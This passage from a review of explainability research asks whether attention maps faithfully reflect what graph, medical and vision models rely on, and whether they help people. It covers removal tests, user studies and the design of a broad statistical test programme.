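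In one of their examples, a link has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. Its first-layer contribution passes through another weight of 0.25 before reaching the final vector, so the link's score is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475. Averaging the two layers would give 0.575 because it ignores the later reduction of the 0.9.

Shin and colleagues tested both scores on seven real networks, including four made of citations between papers. They changed one link at a time and correlated the scores with the fall in the model's confidence. For GAT, the best-known graph attention network, averaged attention had a correlation of 0.05 to 0.37, depending on the network and the number of layers. Their corrected score had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.88. Both scores use the same weights, so the gap is another sign that a poor result for "attention" may come from how researchers combine the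 layers.

The improvement was much smaller in GATv2, a revised version of the same architecture. The corrected score had a correlation of 0.03 to 0.27, compared with −0.06 to 0.06 for averaged attention. The corrected score still predicted fairly well which links would change GATv2's decision, but it predicted poorly how much each link affected the model's confidence. That makes it hard to accept the paper's general conclusion that these networks are "highly explainable".

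The way Shin and colleagues weakened a link may have contributed. To avoid the unfamiliar inputs that deletion creates, they set the link's score to 0 before the softmax. But scores can be negative, and raising a negative score to 0 strengthens the link. For example, if two links have scores of −1 and −3, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Setting the second score to 0 raises its weight to 0.73.

They also used two artificial tasks with known answers. In the first, the model must recognise nodes that belong to small house-shaped groups, and the correct links are those of the house. In the second, it must trace an infection, and the correct links form the path from an infected node. The table gives the probability that a score ranks a correct link above an incorrect one, where 0.50 is chance.

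| Score | Houses, GAT | Houses, GATv2 | Infection, GAT | Infection, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Corrected attention | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Gradient | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

Averaged attention was well above chance in three cases and slightly below it in the fourth. The corrected score matched the plain gradient on houses and beat it on infections. Part of the corrected score's success may not come from attention, because adding up paths favours links close to the node, which tend to matter more regardless. Shin and colleagues compared four ways of combining the weights, but did not test the same paths with all the weights equal.

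Known answers on graphs also need care because there is often more than one. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that most graphs have several correct explanations. For instance, if two infected nodes are equally close, the model could use either path. The paper's benchmark therefore allows a set of correct answers for each graph. It measures how much an explanation overlaps with a correct answer by dividing the number of links they share by the number that appear in either.

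Results from citation networks may not extend to molecules, although molecules are also graphs, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. Removing a citation still leaves an ordinary network, but removing an atom may leave a chemically impossible molecule, and the model's response to it would be hard to interpret. Proteins are closer to text, since they are chains of amino acids. The masking tests developed for language models would be a more natural starting point for models that learn by restoring masked amino acids.

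### Intensive-care records

Hospital measurements are taken at irregular times, and most are missing at any given moment. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, built a model that forecasts each variable from every variable's latest value, time since last measurement and recent trend. They tested its attention on PhysioNet, a set of intensive-care records with 37 variables, using a version of Serrano and Smith's erasure. For each forecast, they erased the three most attended variables and, separately, the three least attended.

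The average squared error, normally about 0.0023, rose by 0.0417 without the top three and fell by 0.00001 without the bottom three. The effect varied widely between variables, with error increasing about 130-fold for oxygen saturation but only 1.4-fold for ALT, a liver enzyme. Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful.

The result for the bottom three follows almost entirely from arithmetic, because removing vectors that hold almost no weight can hardly change the attention output, even if the weights were assigned badly. In one published forecast of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, the top three variables hold 91% of the weight, so erasing them would multiply every remaining weight by 11.

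The training data probably never included such a combination of vectors. Without its top three variables, the model had an error of about 0.044, compared with about 0.011 for the worst of 13 rival forecasting models on the same data. Some of the error may therefore come from the unfamiliar combination, and not only from losing useful measurements. Erasing three random variables, or the three that a gradient method ranked highest, would have helped to show how much.

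A more serious limit is that, under the model's formulas, the measured values don't affect the attention weights. The query depends only on which variable the model is forecasting, and the keys depend only on how long ago each variable was last measured and whether a value or trend is available. The measured values enter only through the value vectors. Two patients, one healthy and one dying, will therefore have the same attention map for the same forecast if their measurement times are the same.

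For a patient with dangerously high lactate, bicarbonate received the most attention, which Joshi and Hauskrecht connect to how the body buffers acid. That explanation is medically sensible, but the patient's lactate level can't have caused the pattern. The attention map may show which variables the model generally uses after a given delay, but it cannot show which of a patient's results were abnormal enough to change the forecast.

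Most of a forecast can also come from the last measured value rather than from attention, because the model adds its attention-based corrections to that value. In the creatinine example, the last value was 8.89 and the forecast was 9.34, so a heat map for this forecast explains at most the 0.45 that the corrections added.

### How much the common pattern proves

In the tests on breast scans, photographs and intensive-care records, removing the parts with the most attention did more damage than removing random parts or those with the least. The tests included thousands of photographs and forecasts, so chance is not a plausible explanation for those results. Attention weights outside text can therefore carry information about what a model uses.

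But a ranking can pass this test even if it orders inputs poorly by their causal effect. Suppose removing inputs A, B, C, D and E lowers a model's confidence by 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 points respectively, and these effects add up. Attention ranks the inputs B, C, A, E, D. The table shows the total fall in confidence after each removal.

| Inputs removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
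| Most attention first | 30 | 45 | 85 | 90 | 100 |
| Random order, on average | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Least attention first | 10 | 15 | 55 | 70 | 100 |

Ranking inputs by attention beats a random order at every step until the last, and the reverse order does worst, as it should if the ranking is faithful. But attention ranks the most important input third, so someone who read only the top two entries on the heat map would miss it. Averaging over many cases can hide the same error, since attention may be right for most of them and badly wrong for some.

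Correlating every weight with its measured effect is a harder test, and the results were much less consistent. The correlations were 0.62 and −0.28 for speech, and mostly below 0.4 for averaged attention on graphs. Comparisons with other methods were also mixed. Class-specific gradients beat attention on breast scans and plain gradients beat averaged attention on the house shapes, but rollout beat Grad-CAM on one set of industrial images.

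It also matters who ran the tests, because developers can choose which parts to remove and which rivals to include, and they have a reason to publish tests that their model passes. Won, Behrad and colleagues, and Joshi and Hauskrecht each examined attention in a model they had designed. Two of these three papers report failures, on synthetic speech and on paintings, which makes their positive results more credible. But each paper's positive results come from a single design, and no outside group has yet repeated them on another design.

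## Do attention maps help the people who use them?

An attention map can be faithful to the model and still be useless to people. Bibal and colleagues point out that if an explanation didn't have to be clear to a person, the most faithful explanation of a model would be the model itself. A map can also do harm by misleading people. Pruthi and colleagues, for example, produced maps that hid a model's reliance on gender.

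Researchers have tested maps on people in three main ways:

- They compare the map with the parts of the input that people look at or mark as important.
- They ask people to predict the model's answers or mistakes, with and without the map.
- They give people a task, such as reading an X-ray, and measure whether the map helps them do it better.

Of these, asking people to predict the model's behavior comes closest to testing whether they understand the model. Comparing maps with human markings doesn't require anyone to use the maps, and people may do a task better with a map even if they learn nothing about the model from it.

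The results also depend on the control condition. Comparing an attention map with the model's prediction alone shows whether the map adds anything. Comparing it with a random map shows whether it matters which parts are highlighted, since any highlighting may slow readers down or make a model look more trustworthy. Comparing it with a map from another attribution method shows whether attention is the better choice. Suppose people catch 50% of a model's errors with no map, 60% with an attention map and 60% with a random one. Without the random map, we would wrongly credit the attention weights with the improvement.

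### Agreement with human markings

*Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) compares attention in sentiment classification with eye-tracking records. With a window of four words, attention and human readers shared about 50% of the words on one dataset and 40% on another, more than random scores did. Some overlap is unsurprising, because words like "dull" are informative to both people and models.

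Agreement scores can also be high because most of an image is unmarked. *Is our attention misplaced?* compares attention rollout in vision transformers with radiologists' annotations and reports agreement on 94.72% of pixels in chest X-rays and 96.96% in mammograms. But the measure counts a pixel as agreement even when neither the map nor the radiologist marked it. If the radiologist marks 3% of a mammogram, a blank map scores 97%, and a map that highlights an entirely different 3% scores 94%.

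Even a better measure of agreement would be weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model can reach the right answer using parts of an image that people would not mark. Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, trained a vision transformer to detect pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung. On some X-rays, the maps highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air, whereas a radiologist would outline the trapped air itself. If the model relied on the tube, the map was faithful even though it did not match the radiologist's outline. It also revealed a dangerous flaw, because untreated patients have no tube.

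A map can also match human markings because someone trained it to. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, studied a transformer that answers questions about images. They compared its last-layer attention with maps of where people had looked to answer the same questions. The rank correlation was 0.32 when the model answered correctly and 0.31 when it was wrong. They then trained an extra network to draw maps like the human ones, and the correlations rose to 0.57 and 0.54, so the new maps resembled the human ones almost as closely when the model was wrong as when it was right.

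### Predicting the model's answers and mistakes

Ray and colleagues then asked people to judge whether the model would answer a question correctly. One group saw only the image and the question, and another also saw the attention map. Two more groups saw a different attention map and an "error map", which highlights the regions that led a second network to predict a mistake. The table shows how often people expected the model to be right.

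| What people saw | Expected a right answer when the model was right | Expected a right answer when the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 64.0% | 50.7% | 57.2% |
| Attention in the last layer | 63.2% | 50.4% | 56.9% |
| Attention from one selected head, with error map | 59.5% | 39.6% | 60.0% |
| Map trained to look human, with error map | 65.2% | 44.9% | 60.1% |

The ordinary attention map did not help. People tended to expect a right answer when the map highlighted a relevant part of the image, but the model could attend to the right object and still misidentify it. In one example, it attended to a dump truck but answered "pickup".

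The combined maps did help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the two middle columns was about 13 percentage points with no map or an ordinary attention map, and about 20 points with either combined map. Ray and colleagues describe the benefit as a 30% improvement, though overall accuracy rose by only about three percentage points. Nobody saw an error map alone, so the benefit may have come entirely from the error map.

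They also built an automatic score to predict how helpful a map would be. It measures how much better the map matches human attention maps when the model is right than when it is wrong. The ordinary attention map scored 0.4, while a fixed blob in the centre of every image scored 2.35. The blob contains no information about the model's computation, but it scored well because the model tended to be right when the relevant object was in the middle.

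A third kind of map scored 14.51. It showed the central blob when a second network predicted that the model would be right, and a random pattern otherwise. Such a map can be useful without being faithful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge this.

An earlier experiment also found no benefit from attention maps. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) recruited 280 crowd workers to predict the behavior of a model that answers questions about images. Each worker saw one question paired with 100 images. Some workers predicted whether the model would be right, and others had to choose the exact answer it would give. During the first 50 images, some workers also received feedback on what the model had done.

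| | Will the model be right? | What will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common outcome for the question or task | 58.3% | 31.4% |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People after feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Feedback helped a great deal because people learned the model's habits, such as usually answering "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the image showed. Attention maps made no significant difference to either task, with or without feedback, and neither did Grad-CAM maps or a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers. However, the 280 workers were spread over two tasks and many combinations of feedback and explanation, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

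Maps may contain information that people fail to extract. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a small network to predict the model's mistakes from the question and the Grad-CAM map. The network was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 65% for a similar network that received general features of the image instead. When the researchers tried the human task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

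Both experiments used models that are now obsolete, but there is little reason to think people have become better at reading attention maps. Newer evidence is scarce. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of attention-based models that combine several kinds of data, found only three publications that reported human evaluations and no standard protocol for such evaluations.

### Making better decisions

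*Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (Bhan, Achache and colleagues, 2023) tested whether highlighting words helps people classify texts. Employees of a data science consultancy each labelled 100 texts, identifying either the sentiment of a film review or the genre of a film. The words were coloured according to DistilBERT's last-layer attention, LIME, SHAP or random scores. The table gives the average time per text and the share of correct labels.

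| Task | Attention | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 10.5 s, 96.1% | 10.8 s, 96.4% | 10.7 s, 95.4% | 11.2 s, 95.2% |
| First genre task | 9.1 s, 80.9% | 8.7 s, 79.1% | 8.7 s, 80.4% | 8.8 s, 79.9% |
| Second genre task | 10.9 s, 85.9% | 11.3 s, 84.9% | 11.7 s, 80.0% | 12.3 s, 83.0% |

People were significantly faster with attention than with random colours on two of the three tasks, and attention did about as well as LIME and SHAP. But nobody labelled plain text, so random colours may have slowed people down without attention speeding them up. (The paper is also inconsistent about the number of participants, giving 100 in one place and 200 in another.)

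Bhan and colleagues used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. People therefore never saw a map for a wrong answer, so the experiment cannot show how often a map would mislead them.

Wollek and colleagues tested their maps with three radiologists who had different levels of experience. Each radiologist judged 160 chest X-rays, first with only the model's prediction and then with a map as well. The attention-based maps came from the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues, which also uses gradients. In a removal test on the same collection of X-rays, these maps did much better than Grad-CAM, scoring 0.04 against 0.12 (lower is better).

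This advantage made little difference to the diagnoses. Correct detections rose from 83 to 86 out of 135 with the attention-based maps and did not improve with Grad-CAM. The three extra detections could easily be due to chance, or to looking at the X-ray a second time.

The maps also did little to help the radiologists catch the model's mistakes. Before seeing a map, the radiologists detected 77% of the cases that the model had detected. The published totals imply that, among the cases the model had missed, they detected only 49 of 120 before seeing a map and 51 of 120 after. Some of those missed cases were probably hard for everyone, but they are also the cases in which a doctor most needs help.

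An explanation can improve people's average accuracy simply by making them follow the model. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes an experiment that tested several kinds of explanation. Non-experts became more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI, while clinicians did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. The experiment was not specifically about attention maps, but it shows why researchers should report results separately for cases where the model was wrong.

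Many clinical studies can't isolate the effect of an explanation because they compare a complete AI system with no AI. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians worked with and without such a system. On a scale from 0 to 100, junior clinicians reported a workload 5.8 points lower with the system, a significant difference. The 6.0-point reduction among senior clinicians was not significant. Either group may have benefited from the prediction, the display or both.

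None of the four main experiments on attention maps reported results for all three controls.

| Experiment | No map | Random map | Another method's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | yes | no | Grad-CAM |
| Ray and colleagues | yes | no | only in combination with attention or human-like maps |
| Bhan and colleagues | no | yes | LIME and SHAP |
| Wollek and colleagues | yes, in the first reading | included, but not clearly reported | Grad-CAM |

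### What people think of the maps

Asking people whether a map was helpful is easier than measuring whether it helped. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts each classify 200 research abstracts by type of study. The transformer XLNet suggested a type, and its attention weights determined which words to highlight. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts' average helpfulness ratings for the highlighted words ranged from about 1.6 to 2.6, depending on the display and the type of study. They rated the model's stated probability above 4.

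These ratings depend partly on how the weights were displayed. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the highlights 2.58 when a darker background marked the important words, but 1.75 when bars under the words showed the weights. A low rating therefore doesn't prove that the weights were uninformative. Carvallo and colleagues did not test random highlights, so it is also unclear whether the experts disliked the choice of words or highlighting in general.

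The radiologists in the X-ray study rated 47% of the attention-based maps useful, compared with 39% of the Grad-CAM maps. When the model had correctly detected a pneumothorax, the two kinds of map did about equally well (47 and 46 favourable ratings out of 90). Nearly all the difference came from cases where the model was wrong, in which attention maps received 41 favourable ratings out of 90 and Grad-CAM maps 27. The ratings don't show whether a map seemed useful in these cases because it exposed the model's mistake or because it made the mistake convincing.

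People may also like an explanation that barely improves their performance. In an experiment reported in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), 480 people tried to identify fake hotel reviews, 400 of them after receiving one of five tutorials based on a simple classifier without attention. This group identified about 60% of the reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, yet 73.8% of them called their tutorial useful. The most popular tutorial, which 90% of its users found useful, did not produce significantly better results than no tutorial.

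## What would a broad test programme have to establish?

Each experiment so far has tested attention in a few models, on data the researchers chose. To support a general claim such as "attention maps explain text classifiers", researchers would have to plan many experiments as one programme and decide what counts as failure before they see the results.

### A definition to test against

Such a programme needs a definition of faithfulness that produces a number. The one in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from August 2026, requires an explanation to predict the effects of interventions that the model was trained to handle. If Δ is the observed change in the model's score for its answer and Δ̂ is the change implied by the explanation, then every intervention in a stated family must satisfy

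|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance that the researchers choose.

Attention weights don't fit this definition as they stand, because a weight is a share of a sum, not a prediction about the output. We can't tell from a weight of 0.40 on "dull" how far the score for "negative" will fall when we mask the word. To get a prediction, researchers have to convert the weight, for example with a constant multiplier fitted on other texts. In this invented example, the multiplier is 5 and the tolerance is 0.5.

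| Masked word | Weight | Predicted fall | Observed fall | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.40 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| "film" | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| "charming" | 0.30 | 1.5 | −0.9 | 2.4 |

"Charming" counted against the negative verdict, so masking it raised the score. No positive multiplier could have predicted that.

A narrow family of interventions or a large tolerance can make the definition too easy to satisfy. If the family includes only masking single words, leave-one-out scores pass with no error, because they are the measured effects. They would fail on the review containing both "dull" and "tedious" if the family also included masking both words together. If no word changes the score by more than 1, a tolerance of 1 would pass a map that predicts no effect for any word. The tolerance should therefore be smaller than the errors of a map that gives every word the same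 score.

As written, the definition gives a yes or no answer, and one badly predicted intervention is enough for a no. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg argued for degrees of faithfulness instead of such verdicts. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find.

The 2026 definition can allow for degrees if researchers report the share of interventions whose effects the map predicts within the tolerance, which is two out of three in the example. They can also report that share separately for different inputs, because a single average would have described neither the diabetic patients nor the others in Jain and Wallace's shuffling test. How high the share must be still depends on what happens when someone acts on a wrong explanation.

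### Six gates

The tests can then run roughly in order of the resources they need, starting with the least demanding, so that an early failure means the rest need not be run.

| Gate | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| State the claim and the exact score | Another laboratory could not compute the same scores, or no result would contradict the claim |
| Check that the model needs its attention | Fixing the weights changes the outputs no more than retraining does |
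| Compare with random, uniform and gradient scores | Attention does not beat random and uniform scores, or a gradient does as well at no greater cost |
| Repeat with other interventions and seeds | A second suitable intervention or a retrained model reverses the result |
| Test on new models, tasks and data | The advantage disappears where nobody tuned the score |
| Test with users | People do no better with the map than without it or with a random one |

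A description of the attention tested would need to be at least as exact as "the weights from the last token to each input token in layer 20, averaged over heads, without the start marker and rescaled to sum to 1". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports that, in one vision transformer, last-layer attention had a deletion score of 0.367 and full rollout had 0.211 (lower is better). A report that "attention" scored 0.211 would mislead anyone who then looked at the last layer.

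Researchers should also choose the score before the test, because a transformer has many possible scores. If none of the 672 heads in Llama-3.2-3B were informative and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 34 would pass. When researchers test several scores, they need to adjust the threshold for the number tested. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* made this adjustment for its 15 tests of other attribution methods, and six remained significant.

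Changes in outputs are a better test of whether the model needs its attention than changes in accuracy, since accuracy can stay the same while many individual predictions change. The test needs two comparisons, one with the uniform baseline and one with each head's weights fixed at their average in the trained model. If fixing the weights changes the predictions less than retraining with a new random seed does, the variation in the weights explains little about why outputs differ between inputs. A larger change justifies further tests, but it doesn't show that the largest weights fall on the parts of the input that the model relied on.

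The comparison with random scores matters because removing almost any part of an input does some damage. In *M4* (2023), Li, Du and colleagues removed parts of photographs in order of importance and averaged the fall in an image classifier's confidence. Grad-CAM scored 0.628, but a random order scored almost as high, at 0.599. The gap between removing the least and the most important parts first separated them clearly, at 0.424 for Grad-CAM and 0.008 for the random order.

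Uniform scores don't rank words, so in a ranking test they are equivalent to removing words in random order. They become a separate baseline when scores must predict the size of each effect, as in the 2026 definition. If most words have small effects, a map that predicts the same small fall for every word may have a low average error, and attention needs a lower error than that map.

Another useful check is to draw the map for a model trained on random labels. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes image experiments that used this check and another that randomised a network's parameters. Only two of the gradient-based methods tested fully passed both. Many of the others produced sensible-looking maps for a network that could do no better than chance. Chaszczewicz adds that a failure may be due to a particular combination of method, network and task, so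 it doesn't show that the method fails everywhere.

Madsen and colleagues pointed out that attention's main advantage over gradients used to be that it required no computation beyond the prediction itself. Even in their recurrent model, this made little difference to the running time compared with gradients. On the anaemia records, their test took 9 minutes with attention, 11 with gradients and 44 with integrated gradients. In current models, attention may require more computing resources than gradients, because these models usually run on optimised code that never stores the weights. *C³PO* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine text, sound, images and video, had to use slower code to obtain them. It left out the video tokens because the weights for a single run would have filled about 10¹¹ bytes of memory, more than its processors had.

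A rough calculation gives the same order of magnitude. For 10,000 tokens, the 672 heads of Llama-3.2-3B produce 672 × 10,000 × 10,000 weights, or about 134 gigabytes at two bytes each. Saving only the final token's weights takes 13 megabytes. Last-layer attention therefore still takes little storage for long inputs, but rollout requires the full matrices.

Using several interventions guards against a result that holds for only one of them. When *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* changed a model's internal features at the last token only, the scores of two methods correlated significantly with the effects (about 0.28). When it changed the same features at every token, the correlation was weaker and no longer significant. The scores described the last token, so only the first intervention matched them.

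Researchers therefore have to choose interventions that suit the claim, and should require only the results of those interventions to agree. To test the claim that changing the highlighted words would change the output, they could mask the words, replace them with neutral ones and rewrite the sentence without them. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the test must not rely on the correct labels, because an explanation should be as faithful for a model's mistakes as for its successes. The test should therefore measure changes in whatever answer the model gave.

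Each test also needs to be repeated on models trained from several random seeds. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* notes that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can have contradictory explanations for the same input. If attention passes the test in three of five retrained models, it may be a valid explanation for those three, but the result doesn't hold for the training recipe as a whole.

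Scores that researchers fit to data need the strictest separation between development and testing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used erasure experiments to learn how much to trust each head, and *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) takes a similar approach to images, using a linear formula to estimate each image token's effect from attention weights. Testing such a formula on new examples from the same task shows only that it works for that task. To support a broader claim, researchers should hold back whole tasks and whole models. One model's coefficients don't apply to another model, because its heads do different things, so the procedure for finding the coefficients has to carry over instead.

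User tests come last because they cost the most and can't rescue a map that failed earlier.

### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose that attention passes on all eight tasks in a study. How confident can we be that it would pass on others? As an illustration, assume that the researchers drew the eight tasks independently and at random from a large collection, and that attention would pass on a share p of that collection. The chance of eight passes in a row is p⁸. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

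p = 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69

Eight passes out of eight are still consistent with failure on almost a third of all tasks. For n passes in a row, the 95% lower confidence bound on the pass rate is 0.05^(1/n).

| Passes in a row | 95% lower bound on the share of tasks passed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 69% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

A single failure lowers the bound a lot. With seven passes out of eight, the bound is 53%, and a study with one failure needs 93 tasks to reach 95%.

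The usual benchmarks don't support even these bounds, because nobody drew their tasks at random. Researchers reuse datasets from earlier papers to compare results, and those datasets were first used because they were public, labelled and easy to process. M4 uses ImageNet and a set of film reviews partly because trained models and labels were already available. Bibal and colleagues list the tasks covered by each paper in the debate about attention. Of the 22 experimental papers, 15 covered text classification and only two covered more than two tasks.

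Tasks in the same benchmark can also be closely related. Madsen and colleagues used eight datasets: two of film reviews, two of hospital records, three of bAbI stories, and SNLI. If tasks of the same kind always gave the same result, eight passes would count as only four, and the lower bound would be 47%.

Researchers need a list before they can draw a proper sample. A hospital group could list all its text classifiers and test a random selection, and the bound would then apply to that list. Nobody has a list of all the tasks people might use attention for, so no number of passed tests can support a claim about attention in general.

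### The cost of a small crossed design

Counting passes shows how often attention works but not why it works in some places and fails in others. For that, researchers need to vary the possible causes separately. In a crossed design, they test every combination of them. A small one might have two levels of each:

- architecture: a transformer in which every token attends to all the others, or one in which tokens attend only to earlier ones;
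- task: classifying the input, or answering a question that requires finding one detail in it;
- data type: text or images.

That makes eight combinations, or cells. All the models would have the same size and number of layers. With two datasets for each pairing of task and data type, and five seeds, the researchers would need 8 × 2 × 5 = 80 trained models. The uniform baselines would bring the total to 160.

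If training a model takes half an hour on one processor that rents for $2 an hour, the 160 models would cost $160. Testing each ordinary model on 500 inputs, with three rankings, ten levels of removal and three kinds of intervention, would take 45,000 runs, or 3.6 million for all 80. At 100 runs a second, the tests would take ten hours and cost another $20. These figures assume models trained to accept missing inputs. Repeated removal and retraining instead, with 45 models for each ranking and dataset, would require 2,160 models and cost about $2,160.

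Human participants would cost more than computing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of model errors that people catch, a study needs about 385 independent judgments in each group. But judgments by the same person tend to be similar. If each person makes 20 judgments with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the study needs 2.9 times as many judgments, or 56 people in each group. With four groups (no map, a random map, a gradient map and an attention map) and $10 per person, testing one task would cost about $2,240. The researchers could reasonably save this test for combinations that passed every other test.

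The cost estimate covers only small models. Few groups could train the largest models 160 times, so most would have to test existing ones, which differ in size, training data and architecture. If attention weights explained one model's behaviour better than another's, researchers couldn't tell which of these differences was responsible.

### Estimating interactions

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose the outcome is attention's lead over a gradient score in a removal test, in percentage points. The researchers should normalise the scores as Edin and colleagues recommend, because raw removal scores are not comparable between models. Here are invented averages for the eight cells.

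| | Text: classify | Text: find a detail | Images: classify | Images: find a detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to all tokens | 2 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| Attends only to earlier tokens | 1 | 3 | −1 | 9 |

For text, changing the task from classification to finding a detail adds 10 points in the first architecture and 2 in the second. The interaction between task and architecture is the difference between these differences:

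(12 − 2) − (3 − 1) = 8

For images, it is (10 − 0) − (9 − (−1)) = 0. The two results differ by 8 points, which is a three-way interaction. In these invented data, the architecture changes the effect of the task for text but not for images. The average lead over all eight cells is 4.5 points, which shows none of these differences and is far from the actual lead in most of the cells.

Published results show that the gap between explanation methods can depend on the dataset. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) compared rollout with three other methods for explaining vision transformers, on a scale where a random order would score about zero. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27 and the best method, which the paper introduced, scored 0.38. On photographs from the VOC collection, rollout scored 0.15 and the best method scored 0.46. Rollout came last on both datasets, but its gap to the best method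 was almost three times as large on VOC.

Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating an average, because the errors of all the cells add up. Suppose that attention's lead varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 4 points and between seeds with another 4, independently in each cell. With two datasets and five seeds for each, the standard error of the text interaction is

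√[4 × (16/2 + 16/10)] ≈ 6.2 points

An interaction of 8 points would then be hard to distinguish from zero. If the researchers still trained 80 models but used five datasets per cell with two seeds each, the standard error would fall to 4.4. With ten datasets and one seed each it would be 3.6, but they could no longer measure how much retraining changes the maps. Three-way interactions involve all eight cells, so their standard errors are about 1.4 times as large. Extra datasets would be more useful here than extra seeds, although many studies retrain on a few familiar datasets because that is easy. Extra datasets would also help with the sampling problem, provided the researchers drew them at random.

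### What the large benchmarks cover

Several large benchmarks evaluate attribution methods, but they include little on attention. *OpenXAI* (2022) offers eleven measures, along with six attribution methods that don't include attention. *M4* covers more than ten image and text models. It includes methods designed for transformers, such as the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues, which multiplies attention by gradients, but it doesn't list raw attention.

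M4 also compared five measures of faithfulness with one another. The strongest correlations were only 0.58 and −0.59, and the negative one counts as agreement because lower is better on one of the two measures. One of the five compares each explanation with the average explanation across many models, so a method that made the same mistake in every model would score well.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents the largest test of attention, a benchmark of 17 methods and 20 measures called LATEC. It covers images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (objects represented as sets of points in space). Of its 7,560 combinations of method, model, dataset and measure, 540 involve attention. These 540 cover nine datasets, with one transformer per dataset, and each combination uses 50 inputs.

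Klein and colleagues tested raw attention, rollout and the 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues, which adds relevance scores and gradients. The table shows their ranks on two measures, ROAD and IROF. Both remove the parts of the input that an explanation ranks as important and record how the model responds. A rank of 1 is best, out of 17 methods for images and scans and 14 for point clouds.

| Score | Images: ROAD | Images: IROF | Scans: ROAD | Scans: IROF | Point clouds: ROAD | Point clouds: IROF |
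|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 6 | 17 | 13 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Rollout | 2 | 15 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| With relevance and gradients | 1 | 16 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 13 |

On images, attention scored well on one removal test and ranked at the bottom on the other. On scans, the results were reversed. Anyone who had run only one of the tests could have reached either conclusion. Klein and colleagues found that measures of faithfulness gave unusually conflicting results for attention, and recommend more research on why.

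One possible cause is the comparison itself. Klein and colleagues could compute attention scores only for transformers, but they averaged the scores of most other methods over both transformers and two convolutional networks. If transformers tend to score high on ROAD and low on IROF for images, all three attention scores would move together as they do in the table. Klein and colleagues standardised the scores before ranking them, which may have removed some of this effect. Ranking all 17 methods on the transformers alone would show whether the comparison is responsible.

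LATEC also ranks methods only against one another, not against random scores. Even the best of the 17 methods could therefore be poor, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how faithful any method is in absolute terms.

The more recent *XAI-Units* (2025) does have an absolute standard. It pairs artificial datasets with small networks whose parameters the researchers set by hand, so they know the correct score for every input. The paper doesn't claim to rank methods definitively, and success on a network built by hand may not carry over to a trained one. None of these benchmarks, including the comparison of image models in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, combines different architectures, tasks and data types in a way that would show which of these factors determines whether attention works as an explanation.

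### Is a general programme worth running?

Madsen and colleagues found that the faithfulness of every method they tested depended on both the model and the task. They conclude that no general recommendation is possible and that practitioners have to measure faithfulness for their own model and task. If so, a hospital would learn more about its own classifier by testing it than from a programme that tested a hundred others.

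Chaszczewicz argues more broadly against explanation methods that are supposed to work for any task. Gradient maps, attention maps and explanations for graph networks have all followed the same course. Researchers introduced each method with a few simple demonstrations, others showed that it could fail, and later tests contradicted one another. Chaszczewicz would rather develop an explanation for one real use and test it there, and recommends treating any explanation without guarantees for the task as a black box itself.

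Even a test on one real use may be inconclusive. Chaszczewicz describes two studies of credit card fraud that used the same problem and group of experts. Their set-ups differed only slightly, but one found that explanations improved results and the other found no significant difference. If such a small change can alter the result within a single task, averages over many tasks may mean very little.

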